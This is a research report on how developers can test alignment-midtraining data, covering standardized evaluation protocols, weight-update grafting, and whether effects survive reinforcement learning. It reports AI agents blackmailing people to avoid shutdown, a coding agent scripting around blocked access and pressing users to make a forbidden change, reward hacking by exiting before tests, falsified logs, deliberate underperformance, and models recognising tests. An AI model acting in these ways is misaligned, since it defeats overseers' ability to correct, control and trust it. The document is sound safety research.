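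A longer run resembles real post-training more closely, but it takes more compute and gives safety data more time to push the scores to zero. There is no established minimum length. Sam and colleagues used a few hundred thousand examples in most stages of a simple recipe, while the run by Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million. To check whether a run is long enough, evaluators can save checkpoints along the way and see whether the ranking of the candidates has settled by the end.

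The choice of benign dataset can also affect the comparison. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers selected harmless examples that resembled harmful data in a model's activations or gradients, and fine-tuning on them weakened the model's safety. Every candidate should therefore get the same benign examples. Because the resemblance depends on the model, the same dataset might still weaken one candidate's safety more than another's, so a second dataset on a different subject is a useful check.

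The number of seeds depends on which source of random variation the developer wants to measure. A model can give different answers to the same request, and both fine-tuning and pretraining can turn out differently with another data order. The five seeds behind the attack success rates of Sam and colleagues appear to be five sets of answers from the same models, so the error bands cover only the first source, though the developer's decision depends on all three. Repeating the fine-tuning takes little compute, while repeating full pretraining usually takes a lot. For an intervention in midtraining, however, a developer can repeat everything from the midtraining stage onwards.

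### A protocol for three data mixes

Suppose a developer has a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters and three collections of 500 million tokens that could be used in midtraining. Collection X contains articles about AI systems that behave well, Y contains refusals, and Z contains harmful web pages rewritten with explanations. The following procedure avoids the main problems described above, although no published study has used this exact procedure.

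1. Train five versions of the model on 10 billion tokens each. In every version, 9.5 billion tokens are identical and in the same order. The remaining 500 million are X, Y, Z, ordinary midtraining text, or articles on a neutral subject that the same language model wrote in the same style. The version with ordinary text shows what happens without an intervention. The neutral articles show how much of any effect comes from synthetic text in general. Spreading the 500 million tokens over the run in the same way each time keeps the timing and the dose equal.

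2. Repeat this with three random seeds, which gives 15 base models. Each seed sets the data order for midtraining and for all the later stages, and all five versions use the same three seeds.

3. Test the base models on forced-choice dilemmas, with the options in both orders, and on harmful texts to complete.

4. Post-train every base model twice, once with safety data and once with the same number of ordinary conversations in its place. Test the 30 assistants on dilemmas and harmful requests, and also on harmless requests that sound harmful and a short test of general ability.

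5. Fine-tune all 30 on the same set of harmless data and repeat the tests.

At the rates Sam and colleagues report, all of this training would take a little over a third of the compute of one 600-billion-token pretraining run.

The developer should choose the main score before seeing any results. In this example, it is the attack success rate after safety training and benign fine-tuning, because customers will fine-tune the product. For each seed, the developer subtracts the candidate's rate from that of the version with ordinary text. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the average improvement is

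mean ± 4.30 × s / √3,

where s is the standard deviation of the three differences. The factor 4.30 is so large because three runs say little about how much the results vary.

A candidate passes if it meets three conditions. First, the interval must lie entirely above zero against both ordinary text and the neutral articles. Second, the candidate's refusal rate on harmless requests must be no more than two percentage points above that of the version with ordinary text, and its general ability score no more than one point below. Third, it must be at least as safe as that version in the runs without safety data.

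These are invented results for the comparison with ordinary text:

| Candidate | Improvement with each seed (points) | Mean | 95% interval | Extra refusals of harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 12, 9 | 10 | 5.7 to 14.3 | 1 |
| Y | 2, 9, 4 | 5 | −4.0 to 14.0 | 0 |
| Z | 7, 10, 7 | 8 | 3.7 to 12.3 | 9 |

X goes on to full post-training if it also meets the other conditions. Z is rejected because part of its safety comes from refusing harmless requests. Y improved on every seed, but the amount varied so much that the developer can't yet distinguish it from ordinary text, so the developer should run a few more seeds before rejecting it. If two candidates pass and the interval for the difference between them includes zero, the short runs don't show which is better, and both should go through full post-training.

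## Can finished post-training be reused instead of rerun?

Even a short standardized post-training run has to be repeated for every candidate, and it leaves out most of the training a commercial assistant receives. Many developers already have an assistant built on the same base model that has finished post-training, including reinforcement learning. If they could add a candidate's documents to that assistant, they could test the documents without any new post-training.

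The usual way to reuse post-training is to train the finished assistant on the intervention's documents, which often damages the model enough to confuse the results. A newer method, grafting, trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. Grafting does less damage, and in the few comparisons with real midtraining it got the direction of the main effect right. But it overstated that effect by a factor of two to seven, because the post-training took place before the change was added and so couldn't weaken the effect.

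### What direct training does to a finished assistant

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a model trains on generated articles, stories or reports describing a fact, value or behaviour that the developer wants it to absorb. The faithful way to test documents meant for midtraining is to train the base model on them and then post-train it. Researchers often train a post-trained model on them instead. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) normally trained models on their documents before any instruction tuning, but they started from an instruction-tuned model for their tests of misbehaving AI agents. One of them explained in the online discussion of the paper that they wanted to see whether the documents would reduce misalignment in production models.

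Researchers often take the same shortcut when they build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw to study. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested several public collections and reported that almost every organism had much less consistent preferences than the model it came from. In one group, 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, an AI system and a laboratory that exist only in the training documents. One model brought up PRISM-4 when asked what had inspired a book's author.

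Some of this evidence is disputed. One organism's rate of correctly formatted reasoning fell from 100% to 56%, but a developer of these models replied that the team had trained them without reasoning, which probably explains the drop. Another commenter accepted that the loss of consistency might be real but called the rest of the evidence quite weak, partly because training a model to play an unusual character may by itself make it follow instructions less precisely.

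Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured the damage more systematically. They asked models about roughly 150 names, some real, some from fiction and some newly made up, with prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". The belief score is the probability of "real" divided by the combined probability of "real" and "fictional", averaged over several wordings. They then calculated

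separation = average belief in real names − average belief in made-up names.

Qwen3-14B began with a separation of 87 points. When Nutter and colleagues trained it directly on documents from AuditBench, a public set of models with hidden behaviours, the average separation fell to 31 points. The model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The researchers call this loss of separation "reality drift".

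They also had the models choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and calculated

decisiveness = average of |2P − 1|,

where P is the estimated probability that the model prefers the first item of a pair. A model that is torn 50/50 on every pair scores 0, and one that is always 90% sure scores 0.8, or 80 on the scale used below. Direct training halved Qwen3-14B's score, from 65 to 33.

Damage of this kind can make a safety test misleading. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes weeks of failed attempts to improve Gemini 3 Flash with synthetic documents, which often severely reduced the model's abilities. When the team started from a post-trained checkpoint, it had trouble telling whether a model had refused to take a harmful action or had forgotten how to use its tools. The team suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint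 helped.

Probes may be affected too. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on how it was trained. A clear internal signal in a directly trained assistant is therefore weak evidence that a midtrained one would have it too.

### How grafting works

Let θ_base be the weights of the base model, θ_post the weights of the finished assistant, and Δ_doc the change in the base model's weights when it trains on the documents. Then

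grafted model = θ_post + Δ_doc.

The existing post-training update is Δ_post = θ_post − θ_base, so the same model can be written as

θ_base + Δ_doc + Δ_post.

In other words, it is the base model plus the document training plus the post-training that the developer already has. A real midtraining run would produce

θ_base + Δ_doc + Δ′_post,

where Δ′_post is the update that post-training makes when it starts from the model that has read the documents. Grafting uses Δ_post in place of Δ′_post. It therefore assumes that the two updates do not interact, so that the documents don't alter what post-training does and post-training doesn't undo what the documents did.

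The arithmetic requires two models with the same architecture. The document update is often a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer can scale up or down before adding.

Work on capabilities gives the assumption some support. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to avoid repeating post-training on a newer base model. They added the post-training update from Llama 3 to the base version of Llama 3.1. At 70 billion parameters, the resulting model reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 assistant's average performance. They also found that post-training updates from datasets with little overlap pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

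But on MATH, a set of difficult math problems, the combined model scored 49.8, almost the same as the old Llama 3 assistant (50.0) and far below the new one (66.2). Llama 3.1 had more extensive post-training, and the borrowed update lacked what that newer run added. A graft likewise can't show what post-training would have done differently if it had been run after training on the documents.

The two checkpoints also need to be fairly close. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) found that reusing an update works best when the source and target models are linearly connected, which roughly means that blends of their weights also perform well.

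Midtraining normally mixes the documents with ordinary text, so the update also includes whatever the model learned from that text. Nutter and colleagues remove this part with an anchored graft. They train a second copy of the base model on the same number of tokens of ordinary text alone and add only the difference:

anchored graft = θ_post + (θ_mix − θ_control).

This takes one more training run, which several candidates can share if they use the same amount of text.

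### Less damage than direct training

Nutter and colleagues compared grafting with direct training on four hidden behaviours from AuditBench, such as promoting animal welfare without being asked. For the behaviour score, an AI judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 200 responses. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Behaviour | Separation | Decisiveness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
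| Qwen3-14B, untreated | 24.5 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 80.7 |
| Direct training | 60.9 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 75.1 |
| Graft | 53.6 | 69.7 | 44.5 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untreated | 27.2 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| Direct training | 74.6 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 72.7 |
| Graft | 42.5 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 72.8 |

The grafts were much more coherent, but they also expressed the behaviour less, especially in Llama, so they may have done less damage only because they changed the model less. Nutter and colleagues found evidence against this explanation in another experiment, where they taught Qwen3-14B false facts, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They compared the graft with an earlier checkpoint of the directly trained model that believed the facts about equally (82% and 84%). The graft scored 60 for decisiveness and the directly trained checkpoint scored 33, so at least for these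 facts, the graft did less damage for a similar level of belief.

The advantage was smaller in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In a single training run, grafting lowered decisiveness by 4 points and direct training lowered it by 11. The grafted model showed the behaviour slightly more than the directly trained one.

A simpler remedy is to put a marker before every document, so that the model learns to associate the content with the marker. In Qwen3-14B, this cut the directly trained model's belief in made-up names from 59% to 28%, close to the 23% for a graft without markers, but it also lowered the behaviour score by 13 points.

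### Comparison with a real midtraining run

A graft can do less damage than the shortcut and still be a poor forecast, so Nutter and colleagues tested its accuracy by running midtraining and post-training themselves. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model on 13.6 million tokens of animal-welfare documents and an equal amount of educational web text. They trained a control on 27 million tokens of web text alone. They then post-trained both models on about 200,000 examples of conversation, science and software engineering. The graft and the direct version both used the post-trained control as their starting assistant. The table shows averages over two seeds.

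| Measure | Control | Midtrained | Graft | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 29 | 46 | 72 | 66 |
| Decisiveness | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 75 | 74 | 64 | 54 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82 | 92 | 65 | 3 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5 | 7 | 32 | 47 |
| Refusals of unsafe requests | 82 | 82 | 94 | 97 |

The graft correctly showed that the documents would make the model promote animal welfare. But it raised the behaviour score by 44 points, about two and a half times the 17-point rise from real midtraining. Direct training overstated the effect slightly less.

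The graft matched the midtrained model on coherence and most abilities more closely than direct training did, though often not very closely. The graft gave made-up names a 50% chance of being real, compared with 61% for direct training, while the midtrained model was only 5 points above the control.

The refusal scores show that grafts can mislead safety work. A developer who looked only at the graft would have concluded that documents about animal welfare make a model refuse 12 points more unsafe requests, but real midtraining had no such effect. The extra refusals seem to be a side effect of adding the update to a finished assistant, since direct training produced them too. Comparing the graft with one made from neutral documents would remove most of them from the measured effect.

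Nutter and colleagues also tried direct training at lower learning rates. At a fifth of the usual rate, the behaviour score was 57 and the mathematics score 87, both closer to the midtrained model's 46 and 92 than the graft's were. This was a single run, with no coherence scores reported. Still, direct training at a lower rate might predict the midtrained model's scores better than the main comparison suggests, and a developer could try both methods with little compute.

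The post-training in this experiment was also short and included no reinforcement learning. A longer run might have removed more of the 17-point effect or made the comparison less reliable in some other way.

### Where in training to learn the update

The public Olmo 3 checkpoints let Nutter and colleagues test whether the update really has to come from a base model. They trained animal-welfare adapters on the 32-billion-parameter model at the end of midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at the end of post-training. They then applied each adapter to every post-training checkpoint on the same branch. These are the results on the final checkpoints:

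| Where the adapter was trained | Instruct: decisiveness | Instruct: separation | Think: decisiveness | Think: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 61.3 | 72.1 | 33.2 | 34.8 |
| End of midtraining | 63.4 | 69.5 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Any later stage | 31.9 to 44.2 | 41.8 to 48.7 | 18.0 to 21.6 | 18.1 to 20.3 |

Only the adapter trained before instruction tuning preserved coherence, and it did so at every later stage. An adapter from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint damaged coherence about as much as one from the finished model. A developer can therefore train one adapter at the end of midtraining and reuse it on new post-trained versions.

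Part of the reason may be that this adapter taught the model less. On the final Instruct model, its behaviour score was 42, against 57 for direct training. When asked open questions about the entities invented for the documents, the directly trained model treated the entities as real 90% of the time and the grafted model never did. Nutter and colleagues had matched the two for strength for the false facts, but they did not do so here.

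An update learned too early in training can have almost no effect when transferred to the finished model. *Graft organisms*, the description of a public set of adapters, reports that on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an update learned at the end of the main pretraining stage installed "essentially nothing" on the chat model. An update learned after supervised fine-tuning worked as well as training the chat model directly. In the 32-billion-parameter model, an update from midtraining that taught a different value also matched direct training. These results, all from single runs, suggest that the end of midtraining is a reasonable place to learn the update, but a developer should first confirm that a known behaviour transfers from there.

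### Blackmail in a 120-billion-parameter model

The largest comparison uses another group's models. Cho, Tice and colleagues midtrained versions of Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on documents about a written constitution for AI and released checkpoints from several stages. They trained a control on ordinary text instead. In the main test, an AI agent working with a company's email can use blackmail to avoid being replaced.

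Nutter and colleagues made an anchored graft from a control model and a model trained on constitutional documents. They subtracted the control's weights from the other model's, using weights from before supervised fine-tuning, and added the difference to the fine-tuned control. The table gives blackmail rates at each stage.

| Stage | Control | Midtrained | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before supervised fine-tuning | 19% | 0% | not applicable |
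| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the documents seemed to have solved the problem. Afterwards, most of the benefit was gone. The retained effect is

(37 − 31.5) / (19 − 0) = 0.29

after supervised fine-tuning and 0.66 after reinforcement learning. It is higher at the later stage because the control got worse while the midtrained model barely changed. Each rate after fine-tuning comes from 400 samples, so the 5.5-point gap could be chance, while the later 12.5-point gap is too large for that. The first row comes from Cho and colleagues and the others from Nutter and colleagues, so differences in testing may account for some of the jump between them.

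The graft looked like the midtrained model before fine-tuning. Going by the graft, the documents would reduce blackmail by 36 points after supervised fine-tuning, about 6.5 times the real reduction, and by 45 points after reinforcement learning, about 3.5 times the real reduction.

The order of the steps explains this. In the real run, fine-tuning started from weights that already contained the effect of the documents, and it could change those weights. The graft added the document update at full strength after fine-tuning was finished. The same applies to reinforcement learning, because Nutter and colleagues added the control's reinforcement learning update to the grafted model instead of training it further. The 0.2% is therefore not evidence that the effect would survive reinforcement learning.

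The low rates are probably not due to the graft losing its ability to use tools, which is the problem Google DeepMind ran into. The graft scored within five points of the control on email tasks with tools.

Nutter and colleagues propose using grafts to see the direction of the data's effect before adding the data to midtraining. The grafts gave the right direction for both blackmail and the dilemmas from *Alignment Pretraining*. On the dilemmas, after supervised fine-tuning, the graft and the midtrained model both chose the aligned action 98% of the time, compared with 95% for the control.

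On other tests, the graft's results were less like the midtrained model's. When testers pressured the models to give up an aligned position, the graft stayed aligned in 98% of cases and the control in 90%, but the midtrained model in only 86%. On an honesty test, the midtrained model lied in 15% of cases, compared with 21% for the control and 23% for the graft. That test had only 75 questions, so the midtrained model beat the control by just five answers. A graft probably can't predict effects as small as these.

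### When a graft misses an effect

Grafts tend to overstate effects, but they can also hide them, so a graft result is not a reliable upper limit. A developer who drops every document that fails to help in a graft will sometimes drop useful ones.

The clearest example involves emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrowly harmful training. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on conversations containing bad medical advice. After direct training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15% of the time. The grafted model did so only 0.13% of the time, so a developer testing it would have declared the data harmless. When the researchers added the same update at three times its normal strength, the rate rose to 15.8%, and 87% of the answers were still coherent. With risky financial advice, the rate rose from zero at normal strength to 12.2% at two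 and a half times that strength.

This mismatch appeared only with data in chat format, so it may not affect ordinary midtraining documents. Developers could try several strengths as a precaution, but they can't know in advance which one matches a real training run. Increasing the strength doesn't always work either. In the experiment with false facts, it quickly broke both the grafted and the directly trained models.

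Some interventions work mainly by changing what the model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they read beforehand. If a developer adds those documents as a graft after fine-tuning, the documents can no longer influence how the model interprets the fine-tuning. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suspect that grafting may work because the document training and general post-training are largely unrelated.

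A developer can get around part of the problem by training the grafted model further. The new training then acts on the documents' effect, although all the earlier post-training still took place without it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the grafted model's behaviour score started 32 points below that of the directly trained model, but the gap shrank to 2 points after both trained on conversations meant to teach them to conceal the behaviour. Some of those conversations displayed the behaviour, so they may have taught it again. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, also started from grafts, to test reinforcement learning on a model that could already reason reliably.

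Neither comparison with real midtraining included two competing sets of documents. Grafts might exaggerate one set's effect much more than another's, as base-model scores did for documents added at different times, and the better set could then score worse. A developer could check this by grafting two document sets whose results after full post-training are already known.

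## Do the measured effects survive reasoning and reinforcement learning?

Grafting adds the effect of the documents after reinforcement learning, and most experiments that post-trained their candidates stopped at supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Commercial assistants also go through a lot of reinforcement learning, some of it to make them reason at length before they answer. Few teams have followed a pretraining intervention through that stage, and the two most informative experiments had conflicting results. OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved AI had little effect on how a reasoning model acted in conversations and agent tasks. Anthropic found that models trained on related documents behaved better in agent tests, and that this advantage lasted throughout reinforcement learning.

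The two teams used different documents and rewarded different behaviour, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The test results are also uncertain because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### The dispute over pretraining's influence

In 2025, the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more. The group had published "AI 2027", a scenario about dangerously misaligned AI, and some critics worried that later models trained on such stories would imitate them. The group replied that Claude 4 had presumably been trained on a great deal of science fiction, but mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be. Its responses even seemed to reflect Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal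 rights, which is rare among fictional robots.

The group expected reinforcement learning to become more influential over time. A model that practises on hard mathematics and coding problems may come to value success above everything else. The group gave the example of a coding agent at Replit, a software company, that edited a critical file against its instructions. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around this, then tried to persuade users to make the change. The group cited an estimate that reasoning training would grow from 1–10% of compute to half by 2026. It had no formal argument that training with a larger share of compute has more influence on a model's values, only an intuition that the two are related.

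As experimental support, the AI Futures Project cited a study by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the task's designers intended. The researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents in which Claude reward-hacks constantly, and another on documents in which it never does. The first version then reward-hacked more often. This tendency dropped sharply after every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour, although a slight increase remained in one condition.

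Supporters of alignment pretraining think it sets a starting point whose influence lasts. Tice and colleagues' results partly support this view, since the aligned documents kept most of their effect, but the study included no reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a more general reason to expect lasting influence. They describe alignment elasticity, the tendency of models to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour, and found it to be stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. Tice and colleagues did not find such a drift after harmless fine-tuning.

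Both sides could be right if post-training determines a model's behaviour in the situations it covers and pretraining determines it elsewhere. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post suggested something like this, and Anthropic later explained the misbehaviour of its Claude 4 models in a similar way. On this view, pretraining's influence would be hardest to see in ordinary conversations with Claude, which were the group's main evidence.

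### OpenAI's experiment with a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether Tice and colleagues' findings would hold in something closer to a commercial reasoning model. It started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from the earlier study (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misaligned documents, without mixing in ordinary text. The third copy skipped this training.

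All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with rewards based on verifiable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on competitive programming problems.

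OpenAI used three families of alignment tests, and had the models reason before they answered or acted:

| Tests | Aligned compared with misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice dilemmas from the earlier study | Aligned better | Aligned better, misaligned worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five; each better on one | Both at least as good on every test |
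| Agent tasks | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

The three models ranked as expected on the dilemmas, which resemble the documents most closely. The differences between the models were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and even smaller on the textbook questions, for which nobody had written documents.

The chat tests included real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI selected because they tend to elicit deception, and questions about whether a reply follows OpenAI's written rules. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In the agent tasks, models could secretly break rules, underperform on purpose or cheat on coding problems that have no honest solution. The model trained on aligned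 documents scored best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with another AI agent, but worst on a test of checking a long document.

Compared with no documents, training on misaligned documents produced much the same improvement in chat as training on aligned ones. Without the misaligned version, OpenAI might have credited the improvement to the good examples. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment more salient, perhaps helping the models learn desirable behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. This would fit the earlier finding that some toxic training data made models easier to correct. The improvement could also come from extra training on synthetic documents of any kind, since the third version skipped the document training. A version trained on documents about a neutral subject would have tested that.

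Reinforcement learning changed scores on the chat and agent tests more than the documents did, which supports the AI Futures Project's view of the influence of post-training. The group also expected training on coding and mathematics to push models towards power-seeking, but in this experiment scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI calls these results preliminary. It tried only one kind of document, 340 million tokens may be too few, and documents introduced earlier in pretraining might have a more lasting effect. A developer who relied on the dilemmas would have been misled no matter when they ran them, because the dilemmas still showed a difference between the models after reinforcement learning, when the agent tasks did not.

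### Anthropic's stories and constitutional documents

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with the finding that finished Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios where they worked as agents and faced a shutdown. In some versions of the test, Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time. Most of the safety training for these models was chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training did not cover agent tasks well enough, so the models treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters tend to do in such stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

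The team tried to change these expectations by training a base model on documents before a short round of ordinary chat fine-tuning. Some documents were fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Others discussed the constitution directly. The stories did not target blackmail or the other situations in the tests. Even 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, and a large collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

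In these experiments, models that remembered the constitution's contents better also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less. A short factual test might therefore give developers an early way to compare document sets. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, so better recall may partly reflect more training text. Recall also doesn't guarantee that a model has adopted the values. After the training, the models still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

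To see whether the gains would last, the team prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku class and trained each with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The baseline had only generic fine-tuning on chat and agent data. The second version trained on constitutional documents before the same fine-tuning, so only the documents differed. The remaining two combined the documents with better fine-tuning data, about harmlessness for one and the model's own values for the other.

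Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that were better aligned at the start kept their lead throughout the run, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably. This is good evidence for testing candidates after a short fine-tuning run, at least if the later reinforcement learning also rewards good conduct. In another Anthropic experiment, a reduced, alignment-focused version of its usual post-training lowered the misbehaviour rate of a Haiku-class model only slightly before progress stalled. Even post-training meant to make a model safer does not always remove a tendency from pretraining.

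Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack in training tasks that encourage it. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and those models never blackmail in Anthropic's tests. But the models' safety training also changed in many other ways, so we can't tell from their perfect scores how much the documents contributed.

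### Why the results differ

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | AI systems facing specific dilemmas | Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AI |
| Model | About the size of o4-mini | Haiku class |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Harmlessness |
| Document controls | No documents; misaligned documents | No documents |
| Tests unlike the documents | Seven chat tests and two suites of agent tasks | Agent scenarios and automated audits |

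The difference in reinforcement learning is probably the most important. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the documents and this training reinforced each other. OpenAI rewarded its models only for solving problems, so that stage did not build on what the aligned documents had taught. Neither team tried the other's combination of documents and rewards. Training on constitutional documents, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding alone, would show whether the documents' effects last without rewards for harmless behaviour.

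The character in the documents may also matter. Anthropic's documents describe Claude, or an AI that follows Claude's constitution, and post-training then teaches the model to be Claude. OpenAI's documents describe various AI systems, and a model might not apply their example to itself. The AI Futures Project mentions an expert who thought self-fulfilling effects were more of a concern when documents name a specific model. Anthropic also emphasized an AI's reasons and inner life more, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Tice and colleagues' documents explain the AI's choices too.

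The results disagree less on blackmail, the one scenario that both teams tested, using versions of the same test. Aligned documents helped in both experiments, but in OpenAI's, misaligned documents also improved the blackmail score. Anthropic didn't test misaligned or neutral documents, so some of its improvement could come from making the model think about alignment at all.

The constitutional midtraining by Cho, Tice and colleagues comes between the two. They used documents about a constitution, as Anthropic did, but their control model was trained on ordinary text, which is a stricter comparison than a control that skips midtraining. Part of the reduction in blackmail survived reinforcement learning, but results on other tests were mixed.

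### Documents meant to limit later damage

Some midtraining is meant to change what a model learns from flawed post-training. For example, a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also become deceptive elsewhere. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this emergent misalignment with a system prompt that permits the bad behaviour during training. The model can then link the behaviour to the prompt, which developers remove before release. Two teams tried to achieve the same effect by training models on documents before post-training.

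O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, the same 120-billion-parameter family that Cho and colleagues used. The token had no prior meaning, so the midtraining documents could define it. They midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of ordinary pretraining data and 300 million tokens of text in which AI systems behave badly inside a "quarantine" marked by the new token and well everywhere else. They then trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations, followed by 18,447 conversations that contained risky medical, financial or sports advice and had the quarantine token in the system prompt. Finally, they tested the model without the token.

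After midtraining on a mixed set of documents, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that saw the same system prompts but had no special midtraining. On tests of broader misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model also kept harmless habits from the same fine-tuning data, such as replying in German or in Shakespearean prose. Documents that focused on other kinds of misconduct rather than risky advice also helped.

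However, ordinary inoculation prompting worked better against risky advice, about as well against broader misalignment, and preserved the harmless habits better. O'Brien and colleagues also found that wording similar to the training prompts could bring back the bad behaviour without the token. The method's success at 120 billion parameters did not carry over reliably to the 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models in the same family. A developer who tried the method on the 30-billion-parameter model to save compute could have wrongly rejected it for the 120-billion-parameter one, and its success at that size would have poorly predicted its performance in the largest model.

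An early test can also get the direction of an effect wrong, as Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They tested the new belief with direct questions, related tasks, debates and prompts that challenged it, and asked the model to judge examples of its own reward hacking. The model had become more favourable to reward hacking on all of these measures.

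They then ran reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A program could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by returning the expected answers directly. The models soon cheated almost every time. The table gives the ranges of their misalignment scores, which average ten measures such as willingness to blackmail or to frame a colleague:

| Preparation | Runs | Misalignment after reward hacking |
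|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The documents made the outcome worse. The two ranges don't overlap. Nine runs can be split into groups of five and four in 126 ways, so the probability that chance alone would put the four highest scores in the document group is 1/126, or 0.8%. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

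Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. To test whether documents can create a new association, they wrote some that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views. Models that learned to reward hack then adopted those views. In the main experiment, the extra documents may have strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and misconduct.

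The starting model was a finished assistant, and training one directly on documents can damage it in ways that midtraining would not. The document-trained models already scored worse on one misalignment test before reinforcement learning. The result is therefore weaker evidence about base models, but it shows that a model's stated beliefs can poorly predict how it will change. Jose and Stastny also discuss a study by Khursheed and colleagues, who combined documents with constitutional chat training to limit emergent misalignment and found no improvement from the documents.

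A base-model test could miss any benefit of inoculation, because the documents are supposed to matter only when harmful training follows. A developer can test this kind of intervention early by briefly putting each candidate through the harmful training. The results of both studies suggest repeating the test at more than one model size and with the kind of reinforcement learning the finished model will receive.

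### When models recognize a test

Judging an early measure requires a trustworthy score for the finished assistant, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Reinforcement learning seems to make such recognition more common. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined the company's reasoning model o3. During a part of training aimed only at capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

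They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring outside the story of the task. It also increased in tests where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain it. Safety training did not reliably remove it:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
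| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

OpenAI does not yet know whether the apparent success in the first row means that the model acquired better motives or only that it stopped mentioning the grader. The second row shows that metagaming can increase alongside misconduct. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%.

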